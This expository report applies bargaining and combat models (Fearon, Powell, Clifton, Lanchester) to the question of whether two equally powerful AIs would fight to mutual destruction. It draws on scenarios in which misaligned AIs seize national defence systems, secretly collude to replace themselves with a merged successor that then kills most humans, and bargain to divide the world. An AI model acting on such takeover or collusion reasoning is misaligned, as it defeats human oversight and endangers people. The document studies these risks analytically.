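# Mutual destruction between two powerful AI systems, and how far its likelihood depends on equal power

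## What it means for two AIs to be equals and for both to lose

AI safety research on conflict between AI systems borrows heavily from the theory of bargaining and war. It usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work and can carry out long plans of its own. Several companies and more than one state want to build AGI, so two or more systems with different goals may well exist at once. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more computing power, energy and raw material, so two AIs with no other reason for conflict may still compete for the same chips and power stations. Writers on the subject disagree sharply about what would happen then.

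Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for Marine Corps University Press, opens with a story about a war of this kind. The United States and China each have an AGI by 2027. The American AGI insists to its government that only an AGI in command can stop a Chinese attack, and on 27 May 2030 it takes full control of the country's defence systems. Within twelve hours the Chinese AGI estimates the threat at close to 100 percent and strikes worldwide. The two AGIs destroy each other within hours, and virtually all advanced technology stops working. People suffer no direct harm but are left in seventeenth-century conditions, and neither side knows which AGI might have won. The story is three paragraphs at the start of an essay on military thought, so it illustrates a fear more than it argues for one. Neither AGI offers terms, and Zweibelson doesn't explain why.

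Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, worries about nearly the opposite. According to *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post that responds to him, he thinks that a crowd of equally strong AGIs with different goals would give people no protection, because the AGIs might cooperate so closely that they functioned as one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story, has two AIs do roughly this. Agent-5 runs the leading American AI company, and DeepCent-2 is its Chinese rival. Both have goals that their makers never intended, and by 2029 both countries have built up many new weapons. The AIs then propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. The two governments take this for a peace treaty, but it is a compromise between the two AIs' goals, which they make because they do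 not want to have to fight each other.

*AI-2027 Response* objects to that ending. It argues that an AI's values run through its whole architecture and might take impractically long to extract, and that the two AIs might prefer to fight rather than trust their future to a successor whose values neither could be sure of. A later scenario from the same forecasting group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also ends in a deal. But its author notes that the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, that it is hard to say which outcome is likelier, and that he chose the peaceful one largely because it was easier to model. The share of published scenarios that end in peace is therefore a poor estimate of how likely peace is.

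### Three things "both lose" can mean

People who say that two AIs would both lose a war against each other may mean that both would have done better under some available settlement, that both would end up worse off than before the war, or that neither would survive. To see how much these differ, suppose AI A and AI B each run 10 datacentres, another 100 are unclaimed, and each AI cares only about how many datacentres it ends up with.

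| What happens | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| They split the 100 evenly without a fight | 60 | 60 |
| They fight to a standstill, wreck 40 of the 100 and split the rest | 40 | 40 |
| The fighting spreads and leaves each with half of what it started with | 5 | 5 |
| The fighting wrecks everything | 0 | 0 |

In the standstill, both AIs lose in the sense that each ends with 40 datacentres when it could have had 60. Neither comes anywhere near destruction, and each has four times as many datacentres as it had at the start, so someone who compared only the before and the after would call the war a success for both.

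Most theorists of conflict compare its outcome with an available settlement. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton calls a conflict costly when everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. He asks why intelligent and rational actors would ever end up in such a conflict. In this report, a *both-lose outcome* is one that both sides like less than some settlement that was open to them.

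Under this definition, both sides can lose a war that one of them clearly wins. Suppose A and B each have 10 datacentres and fight over another 100, of which 60 survive. If A wins outright and takes every surviving datacentre, it has 80 and B has none. But a peaceful division that gave A 100 and B 20 would have been better for both, so if they could have agreed on it, both lost by fighting. The same could be true of any war that destroys something both sides value.

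*Mutual destruction* is the extreme both-lose outcome, in which each side loses its ability to pursue its goals. The definition is based on goals rather than survival because, for software, neither guarantees the other. When Consensus-1 replaces Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, both old systems stop running, yet both achieve a good part of their goals. An AI whose last copy sits on a disk that nobody will ever plug in has survived in a sense, but it can no longer pursue its goals. The bottom row of the table and the war in Zweibelson's story are both mutual destruction.

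### Whose losses count

So far, we have judged losses by the AIs' own preferences. An AI "prefers" an outcome if it would choose that outcome given the chance, whether or not it feels anything. Clifton distinguishes conflict that is bad by the AGIs' standards from conflict that is bad by human standards, and a war can easily be bad for humans without being bad by the AGIs' standards.

If A and B fight with engineered diseases that kill people but leave every datacentre standing, the war is about as bad as a war can get for humans. But if the two AIs care only about datacentres, the fighting destroys nothing they value. It settles who gets the datacentres, like a coin toss, and there may be no settlement that both would have preferred.

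Spite has a similar effect. Suppose A scores each outcome by its own datacentres minus B's, and B does the reverse. Their scores always add up to zero, so no outcome can be better for both than another. The peaceful split in the top row of the table and the ruin in the bottom row both give each AI a score of zero, so neither would have a reason to prefer peace to ruin. The usual case for settlement assumes that training has not made either AI spiteful in this way, which intelligence alone does not guarantee.

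Bystanders can also lose when neither AI does. In *AI 2027*, the deal between the two AIs holds, and their successor, Consensus-1, pursues their merged goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become an obstacle to its factories. A war between the two AIs might have gone better for humanity, or at least no worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term conflict when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and collusion when agents cooperate and we would rather they didn't. By these definitions, the bargain behind Consensus-1 avoids conflict but is, for humans, a case of collusion.

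*The Polarity Problem*, a draft comparing worlds with one dominant AI to worlds with several, raises the possibility of long and ineffectual warfare between AGIs in which humanity is a "civilian casualty". This could happen even if many of the AGIs were aligned, meaning they had the goals people wanted them to have. The risk that two AIs destroy each other is therefore separate from the risk to people, and a lower risk of one can mean a higher risk of the other.

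### Four kinds of equality

"Equally powerful", like "both lose", can mean several things. Two AIs may have equal resources, such as chips, energy, factories and money. They may have equal win probability, meaning the same chance of winning if they fought. They may be able to do each other equal damage, which takes far less power than winning. An AI with a few stolen computers and one effective pathogen or cyberweapon can hurt a rival that it has no hope of defeating. When each can do the other unacceptable damage even after being attacked first, the two are in a state of mutual vulnerability. Finally, they may be equal as bargainers, in how well they bluff, how long they can hold out for a better offer and how much risk they will accept.

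Whether two AIs are equals depends on what is compared and when, as the alternative "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* illustrates. In December 2027, the American company OpenBrain and the Chinese company DeepCent run AIs of similar capability, and strict security on both sides has brought their cyberwar to a deadlock. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power. American attacks, and the precautions against them, also slow DeepCent's research by about 25 percent, while OpenBrain is slowed less. By February, OpenBrain has used its extra computing power to build a better AI, and DeepCent's slowdown has grown to 40 percent.

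Bargaining strength can differ even more from the chance of winning, so that the side more likely to win a war gets the smaller share in a peace deal. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two AIs with goals of their own, Agent-4 and Deep-2, face Elara-3, which serves the United States. At one point the pair puts its chance of taking over the world at 10 percent, and by the time of the talks it would probably lose an all-out war. Yet the deal gives Deep-2 50 percent of outer space and Agent-4 25 percent, leaving 25 percent for Elara-3 and its human allies. Elara-3 accepts because it hates the death and destruction of war and prefers a certain small share to a gamble on getting everything. The scenario is fiction and its percentages are invented, but the reasoning is sound.

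In this report, *power parity* means that each side's probability of winning a war is close to one half. If the war might have no winner, this means the probability given that one side wins. Two AIs can have equal resources or equal capacity for damage without having power parity, so those kinds of equality are named separately.

### Expected utility, the disagreement point and equilibrium

A little arithmetic makes Elara-3's choice easier to follow. A *utility* is a number assigned to an outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added up. In Clifton's work and most of the literature, a rational actor is one that picks whatever option has the highest expected utility. No real system does this perfectly, and today's AI models were not built to. The idealisation is useful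 mainly because it rules out stupidity as an explanation for war.

If A and B are at parity in the datacentre example, each has an even chance of winning a war. The winner would hold the 80 datacentres that survive and the loser would hold none. If an AI's utility is the number of datacentres it holds, the war is worth 40 to each side. If A instead values each extra datacentre less than the last, so that its utility is the square root of the number it holds, its expected utility from war is half the square root of 80, or about 4.47. That equals the utility of having 20 datacentres for certain, so A would take any offer above 20 rather than fight, even though the war and the odds are the same. Economists call such an actor risk-averse, and a rival that knows A is risk-averse can push for more.

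The *disagreement point* is what each side gets if bargaining fails. Here that is war, which is worth 40 datacentres to each AI if neither is risk-averse. Each AI will accept only a settlement it prefers to war, and the settlements that both prefer make up the bargaining range.

A settlement in this sense can still eliminate one of the AIs. *AI-2027 Response* suggests that two AIs which distrust a joint successor might agree on a "probabilistic elimination contract", a kind of Russian roulette that decides which of them is eliminated. With even odds and no fighting, the survivor would have all 120 datacentres undamaged, so the contract is worth 60 to each AI beforehand, compared with 40 for the war. Both are therefore right to prefer the contract to fighting, even though one of them will end up with nothing.

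An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each side, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. Suppose A and B must each decide whether to hold back or attack, without knowing what the other will do. If both hold back, each gets 60 datacentres. If both attack, each can expect 40. If only one attacks, it can expect 90 because of the surprise, and the other is left with 10. A does better by attacking whatever B does, since 90 beats 60 and 40 beats 10, and the same is true for B. So both attack and each can expect 40, although both would prefer 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and one could read Zweibelson's war in much the same way, with the Chinese AGI striking because it expects worse if it waits. Two AIs can both know that war will leave them worse off than peace and still be unable to avoid it, unless something can bind them both to hold back.

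The view that powerful AIs would settle can be stated more precisely as the claim that two AIs of roughly equal power (power parity), once in conflict, are unlikely to end in mutual destruction. This claim allows for lesser outcomes in which both lose, such as long and wasteful wars that both survive, and it does not imply that people would be safe. It could be false because mutual destruction is more likely than it looks. It could also be true for reasons that have little to do with parity, in which case two AIs of very unequal power would be about as unlikely to destroy each other as two equals.

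## Why a settlement exists that both AIs prefer to war

The main argument for expecting a settlement comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight even when they know war will bring losses. He argued that there should be a deal that gives each side what it expects to get from war and spares both the losses of fighting. Many scholars had explained war by saying that each side expects to gain more than it will lose, but this doesn't explain why the two sides didn't make that deal.

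### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, which they can divide however they like. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 20 in damage and effort. At even odds, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so each prefers any share above 30 to war. B gets more than 30 whenever A gets less than 70, so both prefer any split that gives A between 30 and 70.

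Those numbers are Fearon's. If A instead has an 80 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60 to A and 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to B, so the bargaining range runs from 60 to 100. The range has moved 30 points in A's favour but is still 40 points wide.

In general, let p be A's win probability, and let c_A and c_B be each side's losses from fighting, as fractions of the prize. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x, both prefer it to war when x is between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total losses from fighting. A's win probability affects where the range lies but not its width, so a settlement exists at any balance of power. If parity makes peace more likely, it must do so other than by making a settlement possible, for example by increasing the losses from fighting.

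The range of settlements is narrower when the odds are very lopsided. If A's chance of winning is 95 percent, war is worth 75 to A and −15 to B. B would rather give up the whole prize than fight, but it can't give up more than that, so A's share can only be between 75 and 100, a range of 25. B could widen the range by also giving A something it already owns.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) uses a slightly different model, in which war destroys a fraction of the prize. The table compares the two models.

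| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both prefer to war, if war costs each side 20 | The same, if war destroys 40% of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 to 70 | 30 to 70 |
| 80% | 60 to 100 | 48 to 88 |
| 95% | 75 to 100 | 57 to 97 |

In Powell's model, the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is 40 wide, whatever each side's odds of winning. The weaker side can also hold out for more, because the winner of the prize bears the damage and the weaker side seldom wins.

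The last column also covers wars that might end in mutual destruction. To an AI that cares only about its expected share, a 40 percent chance that neither side survives is as bad as the certain loss of 40 percent of the prize. As the risk of mutual destruction rises, both AIs prefer a wider range of settlements to war, and if destruction were certain, that range would include every possible split.

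The range of settlements that both AIs prefer to war depends on how much each would lose in a war relative to the prize, and for AIs that fraction could be tiny. An AI that hopes to fill galaxies with computers may see the loss of every datacentre on Earth as a short delay. If war would lose each side a tenth of a percent of what is at stake, and each has an even chance of winning, both would do better with a split that gives one AI between 49.9% and 50.1% than with war. But if either AI overrates its chances by even half a percentage point, it will reject every split that the other would accept.

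Risk aversion has the opposite effect. If both AIs have the square-root utility from the earlier datacentre example, even a war that destroyed nothing would be worth only as much to each as a sure share of 25, so both would prefer any split that gave each of them between 25 and 75.

Fearon's proof covers AIs that value every unit of the prize equally and AIs that value each unit less than the last. If getting the whole prize is worth 1 and getting none is worth 0, either kind of AI values a share x at x or more. Let e be a positive number smaller than both sides' costs of war, c_A and c_B, and suppose A is offered any share within e of its win probability, p. A values this share at p − e or more, which is better than the p − c_A it expects from war. B values the rest at 1 − p − e or more, which is better than the 1 − p − c_B it expects from war.

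### Gains that do not depend on damage

Two sides with different goals may have a reason to settle even if a war would destroy nothing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so at even odds each expects 50.

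But the two movements care most about different things. The welfarists could remove 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, starting with those that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects that no larger animal depends on, and keep some of every species for diversity. Tomasik guesses that the ecologists might find this about 60 percent as good as complete victory. Each side would then have 60 for certain instead of an average of 50.

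Two AIs with unrelated goals might find many trades that benefit both. If one mainly wants computing power and the other mainly wants rare metals, each can give up what it values less. If their goals are exact opposites, they have nothing to trade.

Tomasik expects such deals to follow power, with each side's share roughly matching its chance of winning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post about states racing to build superintelligent AI, describes the same rule. The rule is sensible because a split in proportion to the odds is always in the bargaining range, since p lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. But nothing in the model makes the two sides choose that split. At even odds, a split of 65 to 35 also beats war for both, and an AI that would suffer less from war can hold out for more. A side that expects to grow may refuse any early deal. Tomasik compares such a side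 to a startup that turns down a buyer, and notes that refusing can go wrong, as it did when Groupon rejected 5.75 billion dollars from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

Tomasik himself raises the problem that if compromise is so attractive, we should see more of it than we do. Two equally strong bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid the injuries. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that charities for and against gun control should cancel out some of their spending and give the money to a cause they both support. Tomasik knows of no organisation that does this.

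He suggests several explanations. Estimating who would win may be harder than fighting to find out. Each side may overrate itself, or the less effective side may not want to admit it. And we may notice the disputes that turn violent and overlook those that a show of strength settles. I'd put little weight on the seals, since they can't draw up a contract. But the charities still haven't made the deal even though they could draw one up, so understanding a bargain doesn't seem to be enough.

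### The claim that rational AIs would never fight

Some people who discuss AI bargaining online go further than Fearon and claim that sufficiently rational AIs would never go to war. They argue that because war wastes resources, the AIs would instead agree on its likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion. On this view, war can happen only if the two sides disagree about the likely outcome. At least one of them must then be wrong, and a sufficiently rational AI would not make that mistake.

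The last step overlooks private information. Fearon accepts that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, but each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, so both can reason perfectly and still disagree. The claim therefore depends on the AIs being able to share what they know, or to settle without sharing it.

Defenders of the claim that some settlement is better for both AIs than war have proposed two. The AIs could simulate the war and promise in advance to accept the result. Or they could fight a real war over 1 percent of the universe, with the winner also taking the rest.

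In theory, both AIs would prefer the small war to the full one. If the damage shrinks in proportion, each AI loses 0.2 instead of 20, so at even odds the small war is worth 49.8 to each, compared with 30 for the full war. They would also prefer it if they disagreed about who would win. Suppose each thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning. Each then values the full war at 70, and no split of 100 can give both of them 70, but each values the small war at 89.8.

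A small war can replace a large one only if it has the same odds and the loser accepts the result. Both conditions are hard to meet. An AI with a secret weapon must either reveal it by using it in the small war, or hold it back and perhaps lose when it would have won the large war. A simulation has the same problem, because each AI has to enter its true capabilities. The loser of a small war also still has nearly all its forces, so it could reject the result and keep fighting.

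Critics of the claim argue that an AI may weaken a hidden advantage merely by telling its rival that it has one, and that the advantage may itself be a way of cheating on promises. Defenders answer that B could promise A a larger share if an agreed check confirms A's advantage, and that B could build a successor AI, under A's supervision, that is bound to keep the promise. The critics reply that if the AIs know too little about each other to make a deal, they may also know too little to agree on how to share information.

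The two camps also disagree about arms races. If an AI's share depends on how much harm it could do, it has a reason to build weapons before it negotiates. Defenders think the AIs would foresee this and, instead of building the weapons, agree to the terms that an arms race would have led to.

Part of the dispute is about what "sufficiently rational" means. Some defenders of the claim include the ability to make binding promises. That makes the claim much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether any real AI will be rational in that sense.

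### What the argument assumes

Fearon's result shows that a better deal than war exists. For two AIs to reach that deal and keep it, roughly the following must be true:

- Their estimates of who would win are close enough for some split to satisfy both, which private information can prevent.
- Each can rely on the other to keep the deal, so that there is no commitment problem.
- They settle on the same deal out of the many available, and don't make incompatible commitments.
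- War costs both of them something that they care about.
- They can divide the prize, or make up for an uneven division with something else.
- Neither has a strong taste for risk.
- Each side acts as one agent.

Clifton lists all six ways in which rational agents could end up in a conflict that all of them would have preferred to avoid.

| Cause of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that a side can't or won't disclose | A attacks because B will probably give in quickly, but B turns out to be willing to fight |
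| No way to commit to peace | The prisoner's dilemma |
| A prize that can't be divided, and no way to draw lots for it | A holy site that two countries claim |
| Both sides stay in a bad equilibrium when a better one exists | Two hunters could catch a stag together, but each hunts hares because it expects the other to |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers head straight for each other, and each expects the other to swerve |
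| Fear that the other side punishes cooperators | An AI refuses all cooperation because it thinks its rival treats conditional cooperators worse than outright refusers |

Clifton argues informally that these six are the only possibilities, though he considers the last implausible. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that agents that know everything relevant about each other can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium if it gives each of them more than it could secure alone, and if they can make promises conditional on each other's promises and draw lots together. (An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for everyone.) So if all their equilibria are inefficient, the agents must be unable to make such promises or unable to draw lots together. If the agents don't know everything relevant about each other, private information can also cause the inefficiency.

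That covers every case in which no efficient equilibrium exists. If one does exist and the agents still fight, they may be in a worse equilibrium. Otherwise they are not in equilibrium, so at least one of them has misjudged what the other would do. In that case, either both tried to reach an efficient outcome and failed, or at least one chose a strategy that ruled out every such outcome.

This is a convincing way to sort the possibilities, but it does not indicate how likely each one is. It also covers only agents that maximise expected utility, so it leaves out an AI that starts a war through bad reasoning. Fearon's own list omits miscoordination because he assumes that the two sides will find an efficient equilibrium if one exists. Powell reports that Fearon later suggested coordination problems to him as a further cause of war. Powell considers this a weak explanation unless someone can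 say why rational sides would end up in an equilibrium that is worse for both. Clifton agrees that the stag-hunt case is unlikely, but he treats incompatible commitments as a central example of how a catastrophic conflict could start.

### AIs that do not mind the war

Clifton's six causes apply to wars that leave everyone worse off than they could have been. An AI with unusual preferences might not consider itself worse off for fighting.

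Two AIs that care as much about hurting each other as about helping themselves have no reason to prefer peace. If they are less spiteful, some deals are still possible. Suppose each AI's score is its own holdings minus half of the other's. In the war at even odds, each expects to hold 30, so each scores 30 − 15 = 15. A share of x gives A a score of x − 0.5 × (100 − x), which is more than 15 when x is above 43.3. The same is true for B, so the bargaining range shrinks from 30–70 to about 43–57. If each AI subtracts 90 percent of the other's holdings instead, the range is only about 49–51.

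Spite can also get an AI a better deal. If only A is spiteful, and values an outcome at its own holdings minus half of B's, the minimum A will accept rises from 30 to 43.3, while B's stays at 30. If B knows this, it has to offer A more. Clifton warns that training could produce spite if developers select the AIs that score highest relative to their opponents, because an AI can then gain by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. He thinks pure spite is unlikely, but that milder forms would make every other cause of war more dangerous because they leave fewer deals that both sides would accept.

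Clifton also considers unforgiving AIs, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything but their preferred settlement. If A is unforgiving and insists on 60, an ordinary B will give in, since 40 is better than the 30 it expects from war. If A insists on 75, B will fight. Two unforgiving AIs with different preferred settlements will always fight, as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit. He cites a model by Abreu and Sethi in which a minority of such agents can survive evolution if being more rational carries a penalty.

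A side that is strong enough may also face almost no costs from war. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a war between AIs and people, but leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humanity because bargaining models don't apply to such unequal conflicts. Under Fearon's formula, if war costs A nothing but A has only a 95 percent chance of winning, both sides still prefer any settlement that gives A a share between 95 and 100 percent. The range disappears only when A is also certain to win.

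Fearon's model leaves out the cost of keeping peace. Two AIs that don't trust each other may have to spend heavily on defence for as long as both exist, while the winner of a war could stop. Suppose each AI must spend 10 on defence during peace. Each then needs a share of at least 40 to prefer peace, so the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks to 40–60. If each must spend 20, no range is left. Powell argues that such costs can lead a state to attack a rival that it could have deterred. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. An agreement to disarm would be better for both sides, but only if each could trust the other to keep it.

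### Prizes that cannot be split, and AIs that like to gamble

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. Two AIs might each want sole control of a particular system, just as two countries might each want the same holy site. Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars between states, because most disputes involve several issues and the sides can usually pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. When a prize must go entirely to one side, the two can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts without a war.

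Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more willing to trade it for something else they hold sacred, so a deal of that kind may still be possible.

Powell goes further than Fearon and argues that an indivisible prize never removes the bargaining range, because war is itself a destructive lottery for the prize. If A and B fight at even odds for a prize worth 100 and each suffers damage worth 20, the war is worth 30 to each, while a coin toss for the same prize is worth 50. For any war, there is a lottery with the same odds and no damage, which both sides prefer.

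The same solution works for AIs that prefer risk. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks the brain's value grows with the square of its size. It would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe to a guaranteed half, because half the matter would give it only a quarter of the value.

Suppose A and B are both like this, so that a share s of the prize is worth s², and war lowers each one's utility by 0.05. At even odds, war is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.45 to each. A sure share is worth that much only if it is at least the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67. Each AI therefore demands about two-thirds of the prize, and no split can satisfy both. An even split is worth only 0.25 to each, so they would prefer it to war only if war lowered each one's utility by more than 0.25.

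But a coin toss for the whole prize is worth 0.5 to each, which is more than the 0.45 each expects from war. Any lottery that gives A between a 45 and a 55 percent chance of winning is also better for both than war. This is Fearon's range again, from p − c_A to p + c_B, except that the AIs divide the chances of winning the whole prize instead of the prize itself.

Tomasik thinks agents with such preferences are rare. Fearon thinks few national leaders have had them, with Hitler as a possible exception, and compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps betting until he loses everything. This is less reassuring about AIs, because a newly trained AI has no track record, whereas a leader who has held power for years has probably not been risking everything at even odds.

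Whether the prize is indivisible or the AIs like to gamble, the lottery has to be binding. Both sides prefer it to war before the toss, but afterward the loser has nothing, and war is still worth 0.45 to it. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties would save money by going to arbitration instead of court, but arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. He therefore treats indivisible prizes and a taste for risk as commitment problems. The "probabilistic elimination contract" from *AI-2027 Response* has the same weakness, since the AI that loses the draw would have to let the other eliminate it.

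### An AI made of factions

So far, each AI has weighed all the losses from war against all the gains. Fearon sets aside the case in which leaders enjoy the gains while other people suffer the losses. Powell models a related case in which a state contains two factions and only the one in power decides whether to fight.

Suppose A consists of two factions. Whichever is in charge takes 90 percent of what A gets, and the other takes the rest. The ruling faction is sure to stay in charge if A fights and wins, but has only an even chance of staying if A makes peace. Each side has an even chance of winning the war, which would destroy 10 percent of a prize worth 100, so A and B would each get 45 on average from fighting. If A were a single agent, both sides would prefer any split that gave A between 45 and 55 to war.

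The ruling faction prefers war, although A as a whole and B would both be better off with a deal. If A wins the war, the faction gets 90 percent of 90, or 81, so at even odds war is worth 40.5 to it. In peace, the faction is equally likely to get 90 percent or 10 percent of A's share, which averages to half. B will concede at most 55, so peace is worth at most 27.5 to the faction.

A settlement is possible if the war is more destructive. If fighting destroys 40 percent of the prize, the ruling faction prefers peace as long as A gets at least 54, and B will concede up to 70. This range is narrower than the 30–70 range for a single agent. In Powell's model, internal divisions cause a war only when victory would help the ruling faction keep power. This is more likely when the chance of victory is high, the war does little damage and control is valuable.

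Goldstein notes that one side in a war could be a single superintelligent AI, a swarm of identical AIs, or a union or government of different ones. He thinks this matters less than the strategic situation the two sides face, but under Powell's model it could matter a lot in some cases. If a swarm of identical AIs all want the same thing for the world, none of them cares which copies are in charge, so the motive for war in Powell's model disappears. If the AIs in a union have different goals, or an AI shares control with a company or a government, whoever is in charge may have much to lose from peace.

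## How the balance of power affects the damage a war would do

The bargaining examples so far took each side's losses from war as given, usually 20 out of a prize of 100. In an actual war, each AI's losses and its chance of winning would depend partly on how evenly matched the two AIs were. A small difference in resources could change the chance of winning a little or a lot.

### How much an edge in resources is worth

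Economists who study conflict use a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the forces on each side into a chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give the most common version. If A has forces x and B has forces y, A wins with probability

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The number m measures how strongly an advantage in forces affects who wins. When m is close to zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances whatever forces they have, and when m is very large, the side with more forces almost always wins.

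| A's forces compared with B's | A's chance of winning if m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% more | 52% | 57% | 72% | 95% |
| Twice as many | 67% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Two AIs with roughly equal resources may therefore be far from power parity. Suppose parity means that each AI has between a 45 and a 55 percent chance of winning. One AI could then have up to 22 percent more forces than the other and still be at parity if m = 1, but only up to 2 percent more if m = 10.

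*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) explains one way to derive the formula. Each side's performance is its forces multiplied by a random factor, and the side that performs better wins. The less the random factor varies, the higher m is. So the more a war between AIs would depend on luck, the less decisive an advantage in forces would be.

Luck matters less when a war consists of many small fights. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (Kearney and Martin, 2019) models a battle in which units fall one at a time. If all units are equally good, each side's chance of losing the next unit is proportional to the number of enemies still fighting. By the paper's approximation, 11 units beat 10 about 65 percent of the time, 110 beat 100 about 88 percent of the time, and 1,100 beat 1,000 more than 99.9 percent of the time. The larger side has 10 percent more units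 in every case, but if the odds of winning equaled the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to the power m, m would have to be about 6, 21 and 99 to match these results.

This averaging works only if chance affects each unit independently. A million identical copies of an AI share every flaw, so one attack that exploits a flaw might disable them all. If the outcome of the war depended on which AI found such an attack first, m could be low no matter how many copies fought.

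Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate m for human wars, so those wars offer little guidance on its value. They describe a study by Rotte and Schmidt of battles since 1600. It found that numbers mattered throughout the period, but that better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points, and better intelligence or morale by just over 25 each. The historians who scored these qualities knew who had won, which may have inflated the figures, though Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the bias is not severe. If AIs are like armies in this respect, counting their chips will give only a rough idea of who would win.

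The formula may also be wrong. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two forces instead of their ratio. With one of his example settings, a side with 10 percent more force wins about 51 percent of the time at 11 units against 10, about 60 percent at 110 against 100, and about 98 percent at 1,100 against 1,000. He thinks the ratio version suits an open battlefield where both sides have full information, while the difference version suits wars in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner tires. The difference version may therefore suit a war in which the losing AI could hide copies of itself around the world.

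The choice between the two versions matters for disarmament. Under the ratio version, if neither side has weapons, the first to build one is certain to win, so mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium. Under the difference version, a single weapon barely changes the odds, and two unarmed sides may have no reason to arm as long as an advantage in weapons is not too decisive. Hwang, who compared the two versions using battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, notes that researchers have not agreed on which is more realistic.

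Equal forces may not give equal odds, because defenders often have an advantage. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula that allows for this. If the defender would win 70 percent of the time against an equal force, then at m = 1 the attacker needs 2.3 times the defender's forces for an even chance, but at m = 10 it needs only 9 percent more than the defender has. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which the war can end in a draw that leaves both sides where they started.

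### What a fight to the finish would cost

A contest success function gives the odds of winning but not what would be left afterwards. For that, the standard starting point is a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out the mathematics. Suppose each unit destroys enemy units at a steady rate k, so that each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies still fighting:

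dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx

Then x² and y² both fall at the rate 2kxy, so the difference between them never changes. If A starts with more units, B runs out first, and A is left with √(x² − y²) units, where x and y are the starting numbers.

| Forces at the start | What A has left | Share of its forces A loses |
|---|---|---|
| A 100, B 100 | 0 | 100% |
| A 110, B 100 | 46 | 58% |
| A 150, B 100 | 112 | 25% |
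| A 200, B 100 | 173 | 13% |

The stronger side's losses fall quickly as its lead grows, because a shrinking enemy does less and less damage. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) shows that, in the same model, the two sides wipe each other out only if they are exactly matched. Even then, their strengths approach zero together but never reach it.

Two AIs are exactly matched here if they have equal fighting strength, which Lanchester's square law defines as the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. An AI that runs half as many copies as its rival would need each copy to be four times as effective to match it.

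Tactics can change the result of such a calculation. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many units, but the other's units are three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the larger army wins and keeps half its units. If the smaller army can split the larger one in two and fight the halves one at a time, the smaller army wins and keeps nearly 60 percent of its units.

The square law also assumes that each side can see its targets. If both sides fire blindly into an area where they know the enemy is hiding, each side's losses also depend on how many of its own units are there to be hit. If conditions are otherwise the same for both sides, the difference between the two sides' numbers then stays constant, rather than the difference between their squares. With 110 units against 100, the winner keeps only 10, and with 200 against 100 it keeps 100. Two AIs that hid their copies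 and attacked each other's likely hiding places might fight like this, and the winner would then lose half its forces even with a 2-to-1 advantage.

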